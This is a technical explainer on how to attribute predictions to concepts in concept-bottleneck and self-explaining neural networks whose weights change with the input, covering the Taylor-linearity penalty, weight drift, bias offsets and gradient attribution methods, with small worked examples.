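# Post-hoc attribution for concept models whose weights change with the input

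## What is a concept model, and when do its weights depend on the input?

A concept model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first scores concepts that people understand, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray or "black wings" in a photograph of a bird, and then combines those scores into an answer. Researchers build models this way so that people can see how the model reached its answer and sometimes correct it. If the model mistakes an imaging artifact for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score and see how the predicted arthritis severity changes.

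The concept scores alone don't show how much each concept counted toward the prediction, which depends on the second step. If that step is a fixed weighted sum, anyone can read the weights off the trained model. In other models, a concept's weight changes from one input to the next, and either the model produces it or someone has to work it out. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, distinguish interpretable models, whose structure people can follow directly, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate method provides for an existing model. Concept models aim to be interpretable, but many still need post-hoc attribution, a method that runs after training and gives each concept a number for its part in the prediction.

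### The two-level template

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, wrote down a structure that fits most of these models. At the lower level, the model turns an input x into concept activations c₁(x), …, c_k(x), numbers that say how strongly each concept is present. At the upper level, a part called the head combines the activations into a score for each class y:

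s_y(x) = Σ_j w_j(x) · c_j(x)

The coefficient w_j(x) is the aggregation weight of concept j, and each class has its own set of weights. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Their example is a model that tells cars from plants using two concepts, wheels and leaves. Suppose a photograph has activation 0.9 for wheels and 0.2 for leaves, and the car class has weights 2 and −1. The car score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. With weights of −1.5 and 2.5, the plant score is −0.85, and the softmax gives "car" a probability of about 92%. Wheels contribute 1.8 to the car score and leaves contribute −0.2. A concept's contribution is the part of the score assigned to it, relative to a baseline that represents the concept's absence, here an activation of zero.

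The local explanation of a decision is the list of pairs {(w_j(x), c_j(x))}, one per concept. The explanation needs both values because a concept adds little or nothing to the score if it is absent or its weight is near zero, however large the other value is.

Bontempelli and colleagues sort four well-known designs by this template. The table follows their sorting but splits bottleneck models into two rows because these models have different heads.

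| Design | Where the concepts come from | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining neural network | Given in advance, or learned by an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) | Vary; a second network outputs them |
| ProtoPNet | Similarity to parts of training images | Constant |
| IAIA-BL, a medical version of ProtoPNet | The same, with expert markings of relevant image regions | Constant |
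| Concept bottleneck model, one-layer head | Neurons trained on concept labels | Constant |
| Concept bottleneck model, multilayer head | Neurons trained on concept labels | Vary; someone must infer them |

Their own summary groups the first three designs as "linear combination". This label describes the form of the sum but doesn't indicate whether the weights are fixed. Like ProtoPNet, a self-explaining network adds up weighted concepts, but it uses new weights for each input.

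### Heads with constant weights

A head with a single linear layer has one weight for each concept and class, which stays fixed after training. If the weight of "wheels" for a class is 2, it is 2 in every photograph. Explanations differ between photographs only because the concept activations differ.

*AnyBottle* (2026) describes the usual bottleneck as concepts feeding a simple, often linear, predictor. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concentrates on linear heads because they make it easy to trace a label back to its concepts. Linear prediction from concepts also works in language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the score of each possible output token is exactly the sum of concept terms and a residual that the concepts do not explain. Each concept term is the concept's activation times a weight that depends only on the concept and the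 token.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* that most bottleneck models use one global function to map concepts to a prediction. This is a weaker property than having constant weights, because a multilayer network applies the same function to every input, yet the weight of a concept can still change with the input.

The paper that gave bottleneck models their name contains both cases. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concepts and f, the head, maps concepts to the prediction. Nothing else connects input and output. The definition leaves the form of f open, and the authors used a different head for each dataset:

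- For birds (11,788 photographs, 200 species, 112 yes-or-no attributes), the head is a single linear layer.
- For knee x-rays (36,369 data points, 10 graded clinical concepts), it is a three-layer perceptron, a stack of layers with nonlinear functions in between. The first two layers have 50 units each.

So the bird model has constant weights and the knee model does not. In two of the bird model's three training schemes, however, the head receives logits instead of probabilities, and the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A constant weight w per unit of logit amounts to w/(p(1 − p)) per unit of probability, which is 4w at p = 0.5 and about 11w at p = 0.9. Whether a weight counts as constant therefore depends on which number we call the activation, and the sensible convention is to use the number that the head receives.

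Koh and colleagues tried giving the knee model a linear head as well, which might seem to avoid the difficulty. Its accuracy was similar to the perceptron's when no concepts were corrected, but correcting wrong concepts by hand helped it less, and they could not explain why. A weight is supposed to describe how the score responds to a concept. The two heads responded differently despite their similar accuracy, so the linear head's weights cannot simply be used in place of the perceptron's.

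### Heads whose weights someone has to infer

In their one remark on multilayer heads, Bontempelli and colleagues write that if the concept neurons feed a sequence of layers, the weights vary with the input and have to be inferred after training with a post-hoc method, such as "input gradients". The remark is correct, but a small example suggests that the task is not one of recovering an existing number, as their description implies.

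Take a head with two concepts and the score

s = 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂

and read it as a car score in which c₁ stands for wheels and c₂ for a windshield. Wheels alone are worth 2, wheels together with a windshield are worth 3 more, and a windshield without wheels is worth nothing. With both concepts fully present, c = (1, 1) and s = 5.

The template does not determine the weight of wheels. The score 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ can be written as (2 + 3c₂)·c₁ + 0·c₂, which gives weights of 5 and 0 when c₁ = c₂ = 1. It can also be written as 2·c₁ + (3c₁)·c₂, which gives 2 and 3, and splitting the product evenly gives 3.5 and 1.5. All three forms reproduce the score exactly at every input. The same ambiguity arises with other formulas, because at any one input the template is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are concepts. In the knee model, which has ten concepts, nine weights can be chosen freely as long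 as the remaining one multiplies a nonzero activation.

Another option is to use the gradient of the score as the weights. The gradient lists the score's partial derivatives, one for each concept. Each is a slope, the rate at which the score changes with that concept's activation. The slope for wheels is 2 + 3c₂, which equals 5 at (1, 1), and the slope for the windshield is 3c₁, which equals 3. Multiplying each slope by its activation and adding the results gives 8, but the score is 5, so the slopes, though correct, do not fit the template as weights. They also change with the input. Without a windshield, the slope for wheels is only 2.

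Contributions must instead add up to 5 if they are to account for the whole score, because the score is zero when both activations are zero. This property is called completeness. The 2 belongs to wheels, but neither concept produces the 3 alone, so it is unclear how to assign it.

"Input gradients" can mean the gradient of the score with respect to the concepts or with respect to the raw input. The Jacobian of the concepts connects the two. It has one row for each concept and one column for each input value, and each entry is the rate at which one activation changes with one input value. When the head receives only the activations, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the raw input as the gradient with respect to the concepts multiplied by this Jacobian. Koh and colleagues scaled their x-rays to 512 by 512 pixels, so the Jacobian for the knee model has 10 rows and 262,144 columns.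 The gradient with respect to the pixels therefore has 262,144 values. To see how a bone spur affects the score through the head, we need the ten-value gradient with respect to the concepts.

Inferred weights also raise a problem of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that the list of pairs is faithful because, once the list is known, the input x provides no further information about the score. For a linear head this is a real guarantee, since the score can be computed by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For a multilayer head, the activations in the list determine the score by themselves, so the condition holds whatever weights are listed with them. It would hold for the weights 17 and −40 as well as for 5 and 3, so inferred weights need some other test of faithfulness.

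Products of concepts occur in practice. Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, built a model that judges the quality of fetal ultrasound scans from concepts such as correct angle and symmetry. They gave the head an extra input computed from products of pairs of concept probabilities, reasoning that meeting two requirements together can matter in a way that meeting either alone does not. They note that a large perceptron could also learn such interactions, but they would not be visible. In their model, a small network computes weights from the concept probabilities. These weights show which pairs matter, but not how to divide the credit for a pair between its two concepts.

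Recent models with multilayer heads handle the missing weights in different ways. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) describes STELLE, which classifies time series using concepts that are logical formulas, such as one stating that a room will reach 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stay above 22 for an hour. A multilayer perceptron turns the concept activations into class scores. To find which formulas mattered, the paper uses integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. The paper presents STELLE as interpretable by design, in contrast to post-hoc methods, but this part of the explanation comes from a post-hoc method applied to the head. It also calls the results "relevance weights", although they are contributions in the terms above, because the formula multiplies the accumulated slope by the change in activation.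 The paper then rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.

*Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that infers no weights. It classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, by feeding the activations of concept phrases (30 by default) into a multilayer perceptron. The explanation is a word cloud in which the size of each phrase reflects its activation. The cloud shows which concepts the model found in an item, but not how the perceptron used them. At c = (1, 1) in the small example, it would print "wheels" and "windshield" at the same size, although their slopes are 5 and 3. The largest phrase could even be a concept that counts against the predicted class.

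Han and colleagues test what they call faithfulness by replacing the concepts with meaningless tokens such as "99" and checking whether accuracy falls. It falls sharply when the concept set is small or the test data differ from the training data, and much less when the set is large and the test data resemble the training data. This is useful evidence about whether the activations represent the concepts they are named after, but none about how the head weights them.

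### Models that declare their weights

Alternatively, the model can output the weights itself. A self-explaining neural network uses a second network to compute a weight θ_j(x) for every concept and every input, then uses those weights in its own sum. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) calls these coefficients local, because they are specific to each sample, and those of a linear head global. Post-hoc methods measure contributions after training, whereas a self-explaining network computes them as an intermediate step of the prediction, so they don't have to be inferred.

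In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) use such a network to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The concepts are the 13 quantities that the phone observes, such as signal quality and the load on each station. For every decision they report "relevance scores", which are the declared weights, and "effect scores", which are each weight times the observed value and so correspond to contributions. Reporting the two separately is good practice because a station's load can have a large weight and still contribute nothing if the load is zero.

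*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that gives each concept a score and an embedding, a longer vector that records details such as a vehicle's color or size. A small network computes each concept's weight from its embedding, and the class score is the sum of the concept scores multiplied by their weights. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) had already combined embeddings with a linear equation over concepts in a model for text. The purpose is to improve accuracy, because a single number per concept discards a lot of information and the weights restore some of it.

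The mixture model of De Santis and colleagues learns only M linear formulas over the concepts, each with its own weights and constant term. A component called the selector uses the input to choose which formula applies. A user can print and check all M formulas, which is impossible when a network can output different weights for every image.

In all of these models, the weights can depend on more than the concept activations. Suppose two photographs both have activations of 1 for wheels and 1 for windshield, and the model assigns these concepts weights of 5 and 0 in the first photograph and 2 and 1 in the second. The scores are then 5 and 3. Because the activations are equal, the difference must come from something else in the photographs. A multilayer head that receives only the activations would give both photographs the same score.

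Koh and colleagues warned about a similar arrangement, in which a direct side channel from input to output makes up for missing concepts. They point out that one cannot cleanly change a single concept in such a model, because the channel may carry information about the same concept. The warning seems to apply to declared weights too. If a user sets "wheels" to zero by hand, a weight computed from the pixels still reflects the wheels in the picture. De Santis and colleagues reply, in effect, that each formula in their mixture operates on concepts alone. That is true, but the definition does not rule out a formula with zero weights and a large constant term. By choosing such a formula, the selector would determine the prediction without using any concept.

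Declared weights pass the arithmetic test that inferred weights can fail, because the model's score is the sum of the concept values multiplied by those weights. But the ambiguity of the small example remains. At (1, 1), a model that computes 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ can have declared weights of 5 and 0, 2 and 3, or 2 + 3t and 3(1 − t) for any t. Its predictions are the same whichever it uses, so training for accuracy does not favor any of them. Ji and colleagues make the general point that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee meaningful ones unless the designers add explicit constraints. For a user who wants to know how the score would change if the wheels were slightly less visible, only a weight of 5 for wheels gives the right slope. The windshield's weight is then 0, although its slope is 3.

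## What would it mean for the weights to behave like those of a linear model?

In a linear model, the number that multiplies a concept's activation is also the rate at which the score changes with that activation. The declared weights of 5 and 0 in the car example lack this property, because the windshield's slope is 3.

Weights that do have it come from the first-order Taylor expansion of the score, the linear function that matches the score's value and slopes at a chosen point c⁰:

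s(c) ≈ s(c⁰) + Σ_j ∂s/∂c_j(c⁰) · (c_j − c⁰_j)

For s = 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ at (1, 1), this gives

s ≈ 5 + 5(c₁ − 1) + 3(c₂ − 1) = −3 + 5c₁ + 3c₂

The approximation's error is exactly 3(c₁ − 1)(c₂ − 1). If both activations drop to 0.9, the true score is 4.23 and the expansion gives 4.2. If both drop to 0.5, the true score is 1.75 and the expansion gives 1. At zero, the true score is 0 and the expansion gives −3. So the weights 5 and 3 describe the model well for small changes in both activations, but badly for large ones.

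In the Taylor-linear ideal, the weights equal the slopes of the score and stay nearly constant around the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made this a training target in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They started with linear regression and let the coefficients depend on the input, giving f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. They acknowledged that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they required ∇f(x) ≈ θ(x₀) for every x in a neighborhood of x₀. Because this compares the slopes at all nearby inputs with the weights at one input, the weights must match the slopes and the slopes must stay nearly constant. For a model built on concepts z = h(x), they shortened the requirement to θ(x₀) ≈ ∇_z f, which is easier to turn into a penalty but omits the explicit condition on nearby inputs.

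### The self-explaining network

Their network has three components. A concept encoder h computes the concept activations, a parametrizer network computes the weights θ(x), and an aggregator g combines the products θ_i(x)h_i(x), usually by adding them. When nobody has supplied concepts, the encoder learns them as part of an autoencoder, with a sparsity term so that only a few are active at once. Users then see each concept as the few training examples that activate it most. For tabular data, the network had no encoder and used the columns as concepts.

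The formal definition sets five conditions:

- g is monotone and additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each concept.
- g never falls when one of the products θ_i h_i rises.
- θ is "locally difference bounded" by h.
- Each h_i is an interpretable representation of the input.
- The number of concepts is small.

A plain sum satisfies the first two. The last two depend on the application, and no formula settles them. The third is the only condition on the weights. It holds if, for every x₀, there are a distance δ and a constant L such that

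‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

If the weights behave like those of a linear model, two nearby inputs with identical concept activations must have identical weights. This limits how freely the weights can be declared, but only for inputs that are close together.

The condition is also weak because L can be any size and can differ between inputs. For example, suppose the declared weights are θ₁ = 2 + 3c₂ and θ₂ = 0. They change by at most three times the change in the activations, so L = 3 works everywhere. The model meets the formal conditions even though the windshield has a weight of 0 and a slope of 3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also wanted g to avoid multiplying concepts together, so that each concept's effect stays separate, but in this example the product 3c₁c₂ has moved from g into θ₁. The conditions don't make the weights equal the slopes, so the penalty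 has to do that.

### The penalty and the weight drift

Suppose for a moment that the weights were constants. The score would then depend on the input only through the concepts, and the chain rule would give ∇_x f = ∇_z f · J_h, where J_h is the Jacobian of the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ ≈ ∇_z f but call this hard to enforce directly. The difficulty is that θ depends on the raw input, so the score need not be a function of the concepts at all, in which case ∇_z f has no definite value. (*Concept Gradient*, a method from 2022, addresses slopes with respect to concepts outside this architecture.) They therefore put θ in the place of ∇_z f in the chain rule and penalize the mismatch:

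L_θ = ‖∇_x f − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

Automatic differentiation can compute all three terms. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus λL_θ, and a larger λ pushes the weights more strongly to behave like those of a linear model.

The product rule shows what this penalty measures. With a plain sum, f = Σ_i θ_i h_i, and its gradient has two parts:

∇_x f = Σ_i θ_i ∇h_i + Σ_i h_i ∇θ_i

In the first sum the concepts change while the weights stay fixed, and this sum equals θᵀJ_h. Subtracting it leaves

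L_θ = ‖Σ_i h_i ∇θ_i‖

The remaining vector is the weight drift, the part of the gradient that comes from the weights changing with the input, and the penalty is the length of this vector.

For the car score, let the concepts be the inputs themselves, so that the Jacobian is the identity matrix and drops out. With θ₁ = 2 + 3c₂ and θ₂ = 0, the weights at (1, 1) are (5, 0) and the gradient is (5, 3). The drift is c₁∇θ₁ + c₂∇θ₂ = 1 · (0, 3) + 1 · (0, 0) = (0, 3). All of the windshield's influence on the score runs through the weight of the wheels, and the drift is where it shows up. The other ways of writing the same score have drift too:

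| Declared weights | Weights at (1, 1) | Drift at (1, 1) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3c₂ and 0 | (5, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 2 and 3c₁ | (2, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 2 + 1.5c₂ and 1.5c₁ | (3.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 |

Unlike training for accuracy, the penalty can distinguish these three models. At this input, it is lowest for the even split, although neither of that model's weights equals a slope. The penalty can't reach zero here because the weights must add up to 5 to reproduce the score and the slopes add up to 8, so the two entries of the drift always add up to 3.

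The penalty also misses some changes. Each ∇θ_i is multiplied by the activation h_i, so the weight of an absent concept can change sharply without raising the penalty. When the score depends only on the concepts, the penalty equals the mismatch between slopes and weights after multiplication by J_h. If an activation has saturated, so that small changes to the pixels hardly move it, an error in its weight adds little to the penalty.

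### Zero drift does not make the weights constant

Changes in several weights can also cancel each other. Let the concepts again be the raw inputs, h(x) = x, let the score be the input's length, f(x) = ‖x‖, and let the declared weights be θ(x) = x/‖x‖. These weights reproduce the score, because θᵀx = ‖x‖²/‖x‖ = ‖x‖. The gradient of the length is also x/‖x‖, so the penalty is zero at every input except the origin, where the gradient doesn't exist.

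The weights still rotate with the input, from (1, 0) at x = (1, 0) to (0, 1) at x = (0, 1). Close to the origin they rotate very fast, going from (1, 0) at x = (0.01, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) at x = (0.01, 0.01). A user who concluded from the weights at the first of these two points that the second concept has no influence would be badly wrong at the other, only 0.01 away. The drift is zero because θ always has length one, so any change in it is perpendicular to θ and therefore to x. The changes multiplied by the activations then sum to zero.

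The length passes and the car score fails because of how they scale. If the weights equal the slopes everywhere and also reproduce the score, then s = Σ_j c_j ∂s/∂c_j. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, doubling every activation must then double the score. Linear functions without a constant have this property, and so does the length. The car score does not, since doubling the activations from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raises it from 5 to 16. Zero penalty therefore allows some strongly curved scores but rules out a simple product of two concepts, which is unexpected for a penalty meant to make models locally linear.

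The ideal therefore requires two separate checks, that the weights equal the slopes and that the slopes barely change around the input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) studied only the second condition in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. They point out that "a stable gradient can be large or small", provided that it stays roughly the same nearby. They studied networks made of units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear, with constant slopes, as long as no unit switches between its two states. If z is a unit's value before the ReLU, the distance from an input to the nearest switch is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all units. Their training method increases this distance, using a smoother version of the objective because the exact one was hard to optimize.

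Their slopes are with respect to the raw input, and the networks don't output weights, so steady slopes alone don't provide a faithful list of concept weights. But the idea also applies to the head of a bottleneck model. If the head consists of ReLU layers, its concept slopes are constant in a region around each set of activations, and the same formula gives the distance to the region's edge.

Another question is how large the region should be. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, object that a Taylor expansion depends only on the function and the point, so nobody can adjust it to a larger or smaller neighborhood. They plot a wavy function whose expansions at 0.4 and 0.5 are very different lines. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) similarly complained that the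 bound on θ covers only a very small region around the input, whereas users want to know how the input compares with the whole data set. The reviewer also wrote that computing θ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability".

The objection about the small region seems right, but it only limits what the weights are good for. We can use the slopes to tell whether a car score would fall if the wheels were slightly less visible, but not to explain why this photograph scored higher than an average one, since that comparison involves large changes in many concepts. On the objection about moving the uninterpretability, the penalty makes the weights describe the score better but doesn't show how the parametrizer arrives at them.

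### What an offset adds

The Taylor expansion of the car score contains a constant, −3, but the sum Σ_i θ_i h_i has no constant term. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from a regression with an intercept, then drop the intercept in a parenthetical remark when they let the coefficients vary. Bontempelli and colleagues describe the resulting penalty as one on deviations from the first-order Taylor decomposition. Without an intercept, that description can be exactly right only where the constant is zero, as it is for ‖x‖.

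With an offset θ₀(x) that also depends on the input, the score is θ₀ + Σ_i θ_i h_i and the drift becomes ∇θ₀ + Σ_i h_i ∇θ_i. The car score can then have its slopes, θ₁ = 2 + 3c₂ and θ₂ = 3c₁, as weights, with the offset θ₀ = −3c₁c₂. At (1, 1), this gives the correct score, 5 + 3 − 3 = 5. The weights contribute (3, 3) to the drift there and the offset contributes (−3, −3), so the total drift is zero. The same construction works for any differentiable score, with its slopes as the weights and the remainder as the offset.

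The weights still change with the input under this construction. If the windshield disappears, they go from (5, 3) to (2, 3). The construction also loses completeness in its simple form, because the two concepts now contribute 5 and 3, and a further −3 belongs to neither. This −3 can't serve as a baseline score, because a picture with no wheels and no windshield scores 0.

Nowosadko and colleagues, whose network chooses base stations for a phone, added a constant offset b, learned in training. They hypothesized that b would absorb the general preference for each action, so that the weights would describe only what is specific to the current state. That is a sensible use for b, but a constant has zero gradient, so b doesn't appear in the drift. In the car example, the slopes at (1, 1) could serve as the weights there if b were −3. At (1, 0) the slopes are 2 and 3 and the score is 2, so b would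 have to be 0.

An offset that varies with the input brings a different risk, which Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, demonstrated. A mesomorphic network takes a row of a table and outputs the weights and intercept of a linear model for that row. They trained one on data from 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, which is close to the car score, and examined the weights for one test row:

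| | True value | No fidelity penalty | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error (lowest possible 0.010) | | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the fidelity penalty, the intercept accounted for nearly the whole prediction, and the weights made it look as if neither input mattered, although the predictions were good. The original design also penalizes the absolute size of the weights to keep explanations short, which pushed the network toward this useless solution. The result comes from one row and one training run, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. With a more complex network inside, the penalty made less difference. The weight of x₁ was 0.49 without it and 0.57 with it, still about 0.1 below 0.667.

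Hammer and colleagues agree that the weights should ideally equal the partial derivatives, and they write down a penalty on the squared difference. With raw inputs as concepts, this is the 2018 penalty squared. They reject it because the exact gradient of a deep network can reflect tiny fluctuations and miss the broader trend, and because training on it requires differentiating a derivative, which is slow and needs a lot of memory. Instead, they freeze the weights and intercept at a training point and use them to predict the model's output at other points on the line toward a similar training example. The penalty is the mean squared error of these predictions.

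This version tests both parts of the ideal at once. For the length ‖x‖, the weights computed at (0.01, 0) and held fixed predict 0.01 at (0.01, 0.01), where the true value is about 0.014, so the penalty now detects the rotating weights. For the car score, with its slopes as weights and the matching offset, the error is 3(c₁ − 1)(c₂ − 1), which is zero when only one concept moves away from 1. The penalty therefore detects such errors only if the training data include neighbors where both concepts change.

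### What the penalty costs, and whether later models kept it

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how the penalty affected accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, λ = 1. The model whose explanations they display reached 99.03%. At the strongest setting, the error rate rose from 0.89% to 1.3%, an increase of nearly half on a task that was already easy. On two tabular data sets, one on breast cancer and one on criminal reoffending, stronger penalties made the weights steadier at some loss of accuracy. Often, though, the penalty improved accuracy, which they attribute to its general regularizing effect. On the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, they report 78.56% but no figure without the penalty, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown.

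Plumb and colleagues report a less favorable result on the breast cancer data. The self-explaining design "seriously impaired" accuracy relative to an ordinary network trained with their own regularizer, although its explanations matched its predictions closely. They compared whole designs, so the penalty may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

For the phone network, Nowosadko and colleagues kept the 2018 penalty with a low λ of 0.001. The average return per episode was 1.803 for an ordinary deep network, 1.805 for the self-explaining one and 1.780 with the constant offset. Each had a spread of 0.2 or more, so the differences mean little. The team saw returns fall as λ increased and interpreted this as a trade-off between stability and performance, but the stability measure in their formula tracks changes in the model's output, not in its weights. A lower value may only mean that the policy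 responds less to its inputs.

Results for the neighborhood version are more encouraging. Across seven tabular data sets, Hammer and colleagues report an average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, of 0.818 with their penalty and 0.808 without. Scores improved on five of the data sets. The largest loss, from 0.787 to 0.752, was on a set with 1,636 columns and only 414 rows, where choosing the penalty's strength was unreliable. A fidelity penalty evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the comparison is with an unconstrained network, and the tree-based method CatBoost did slightly better than both, at 0.829.

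A more practical problem with the 2018 penalty was the size of the Jacobian, which has a column for every pixel. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) say in *C-SENN* that this limited the original network to images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept the penalty for photographs of road scenes, but took the derivatives with respect to the features from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, if the drift is zero with respect to those features, it is also zero with respect to the pixels. Their model predicted driving actions with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.618, compared with 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model. The original network could not run on the data. They did not train a version without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the result.

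*Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) replaces the penalty with one on the squared change in the weights from one time step to the next. The goal is to find out which variables in a set of time series help predict which others. The model predicts the next values from past ones, with weights that depend on those past values. If the new penalty is zero, the weights are the same at every step, and on the training data the model is an ordinary linear autoregression. Rotating weights like those of ‖x‖ would be penalized as soon as the series changed direction. However, the penalty covers only changes that occur in the series. The weights could still vary steeply in a direction the data never take, and there they would differ from the slopes.

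A model can also keep the curvature and display it. *CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compresses each group of related inputs into one concept value, then fits a polynomial in those values, with explicit coefficients for products of concepts. The number of coefficients grows exponentially with the order of the polynomial, so CAT stores them in compressed form. For the car score, a second-order model could have a coefficient of 2 for wheels and 3 for the product of wheels and windshield. Both are constant, so there is no drift to penalize. The user can see how the concepts interact, but still has no single weight for the windshield.

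## What do gradients say about the weight of a concept?

Gradient methods treat the trained head as a fixed function of the concept activations and use its derivatives to compute a single number for each concept. They therefore work with any differentiable head and need no retraining. The numbers are either slopes or contributions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues call these local and global attributions, respectively, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

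Some of the methods work backward through a network's layers, which the formula 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ doesn't have. A head with one ReLU unit can stand in for it:

s = 2c₁ + 3·ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1)

This head gives the same scores as the formula whenever each concept is fully present or fully absent, and it has the same slopes at (1, 1). The table shows the results of applying six methods to this head at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero where a method needs one.

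| Method | Number for concept j | Wheels | Windshield | What it returns | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂s/∂c_j | 5 | 3 | Slope | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂s/∂c_j over n noisy copies of c | about 5 | about 3 | Slope | n |
| Gradient × activation | c_j · ∂s/∂c_j | 5 | 3 | Contribution, sum 8 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (c_j − c⁰_j) · average of ∂s/∂c_j on the line from baseline c⁰ to c | 3.5 | 1.5 | Contribution, sum 5 | often 20–300 |
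| DeepLIFT | (c_j − c⁰_j) · gradient with (change in output)/(change in input) at each nonlinear unit | 3.5 | 1.5 | Contribution, sum 5 | 1 |
| ε-LRP | c_j · gradient with output/input at each nonlinear unit | 5 | 3 | Contribution, sum 8 | 1 |

### The gradient is exact in a ReLU head, but it leaves out the offset

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) test a list of weights by using it to predict how each of a chosen set of changes to the input alters the score, then averaging the squared errors. By this measure, the gradient is the best possible list of weights if every change moves a single concept by a vanishing amount. If the only change is the whole step from the baseline to the input, any weights whose contributions add up to the difference in score are optimal. For the car score at (1, 1), these include (3.5, 1.5), but also (5,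 0) and (2, 3).

In a ReLU head, the gradient gives the exact weights of the linear function that the head computes near the input. For example, ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) equals c₁ + c₂ − 1 whenever the two activations add up to more than 1, so at (1, 1) the weights are exactly 1 and 1. But the linear function also has an offset of −1, which the gradient doesn't include. Multiplying the weights by the activations and adding the results therefore gives 2, while the score is 1.

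Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the difference. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the slopes times the inputs add up to the output. With bias terms b, the output is

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_m b_m · ∂f/∂b_m

The second sum is the offset, here −1. The two sets of terms together are called "full-gradients". Every unit has its own bias, so the offset in a head like the knee model's is the sum of about a hundred terms, and it changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

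The offset can be far larger than the score. At c = (0.51, 0.50), the unit has just switched on and the score is 0.01, but gradient × activation assigns the concepts 0.51 and 0.50, and the offset is −1. At slightly lower concept values, where the unit is off, both attributions and the offset are zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same jump for a unit with a bias of −10 and consider it a flaw in the method.

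Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no list of concept weights can absorb the offset in general. A linear function of k concepts has k slopes and one offset, so no list of k numbers can both stay the same throughout a linear region and account for the whole score. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole score, so its weights have to change within a region. In their example, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking reverses, although the slopes are 3 and 1 at both points. Their function jumps at some other inputs, which a ReLU network's output never does, but x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) is continuous and gives the same attributions.

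The simplest remedy is to report the offset on a separate line. Another is to build the head without biases, so that gradient × activation, ε-LRP, and both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all return the same contributions. The head can still require both concepts for a car, because it can compute min(c₁, c₂) as c₁ − ReLU(c₁ − c₂), though the gradient of this function jumps where c₁ = c₂.

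### What multiplying by the activation assumes

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) traces both the gradient and gradient × activation to Taylor's theorem. Gradient × activation uses the expansion at c to predict how far the score would fall if every activation dropped to zero. For the car score, it predicts a fall of 8, but the actual fall is 5.

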